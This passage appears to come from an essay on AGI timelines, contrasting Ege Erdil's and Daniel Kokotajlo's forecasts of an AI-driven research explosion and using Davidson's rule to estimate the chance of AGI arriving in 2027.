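If experiments are the bottleneck, more AI researchers will not help much without more chips, which is close to Erdil's position. He gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

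Erdil said in a conversation with Epoch AI that in November 2023 he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades, and he has since moved his forecast about 15 years closer. This is a reason to take Patel's shorter forecast seriously. But mathematics is where easy checking should have helped AI most, so being wrong about it does not show that Erdil is wrong about everything else.

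The disagreement makes a large difference to any forecast based on conjectures. Davidson's rule, starting from 1 in 170, gives AGI a chance of about 1 in 240 (0.4%) of arriving in 2027. If AI doubles the rate at which researchers make progress towards AGI, the chance rises to 0.8%. If AI speeds up this research a hundredfold, as much as it sped up the solving of famous problems, the chance rises to about 29%.
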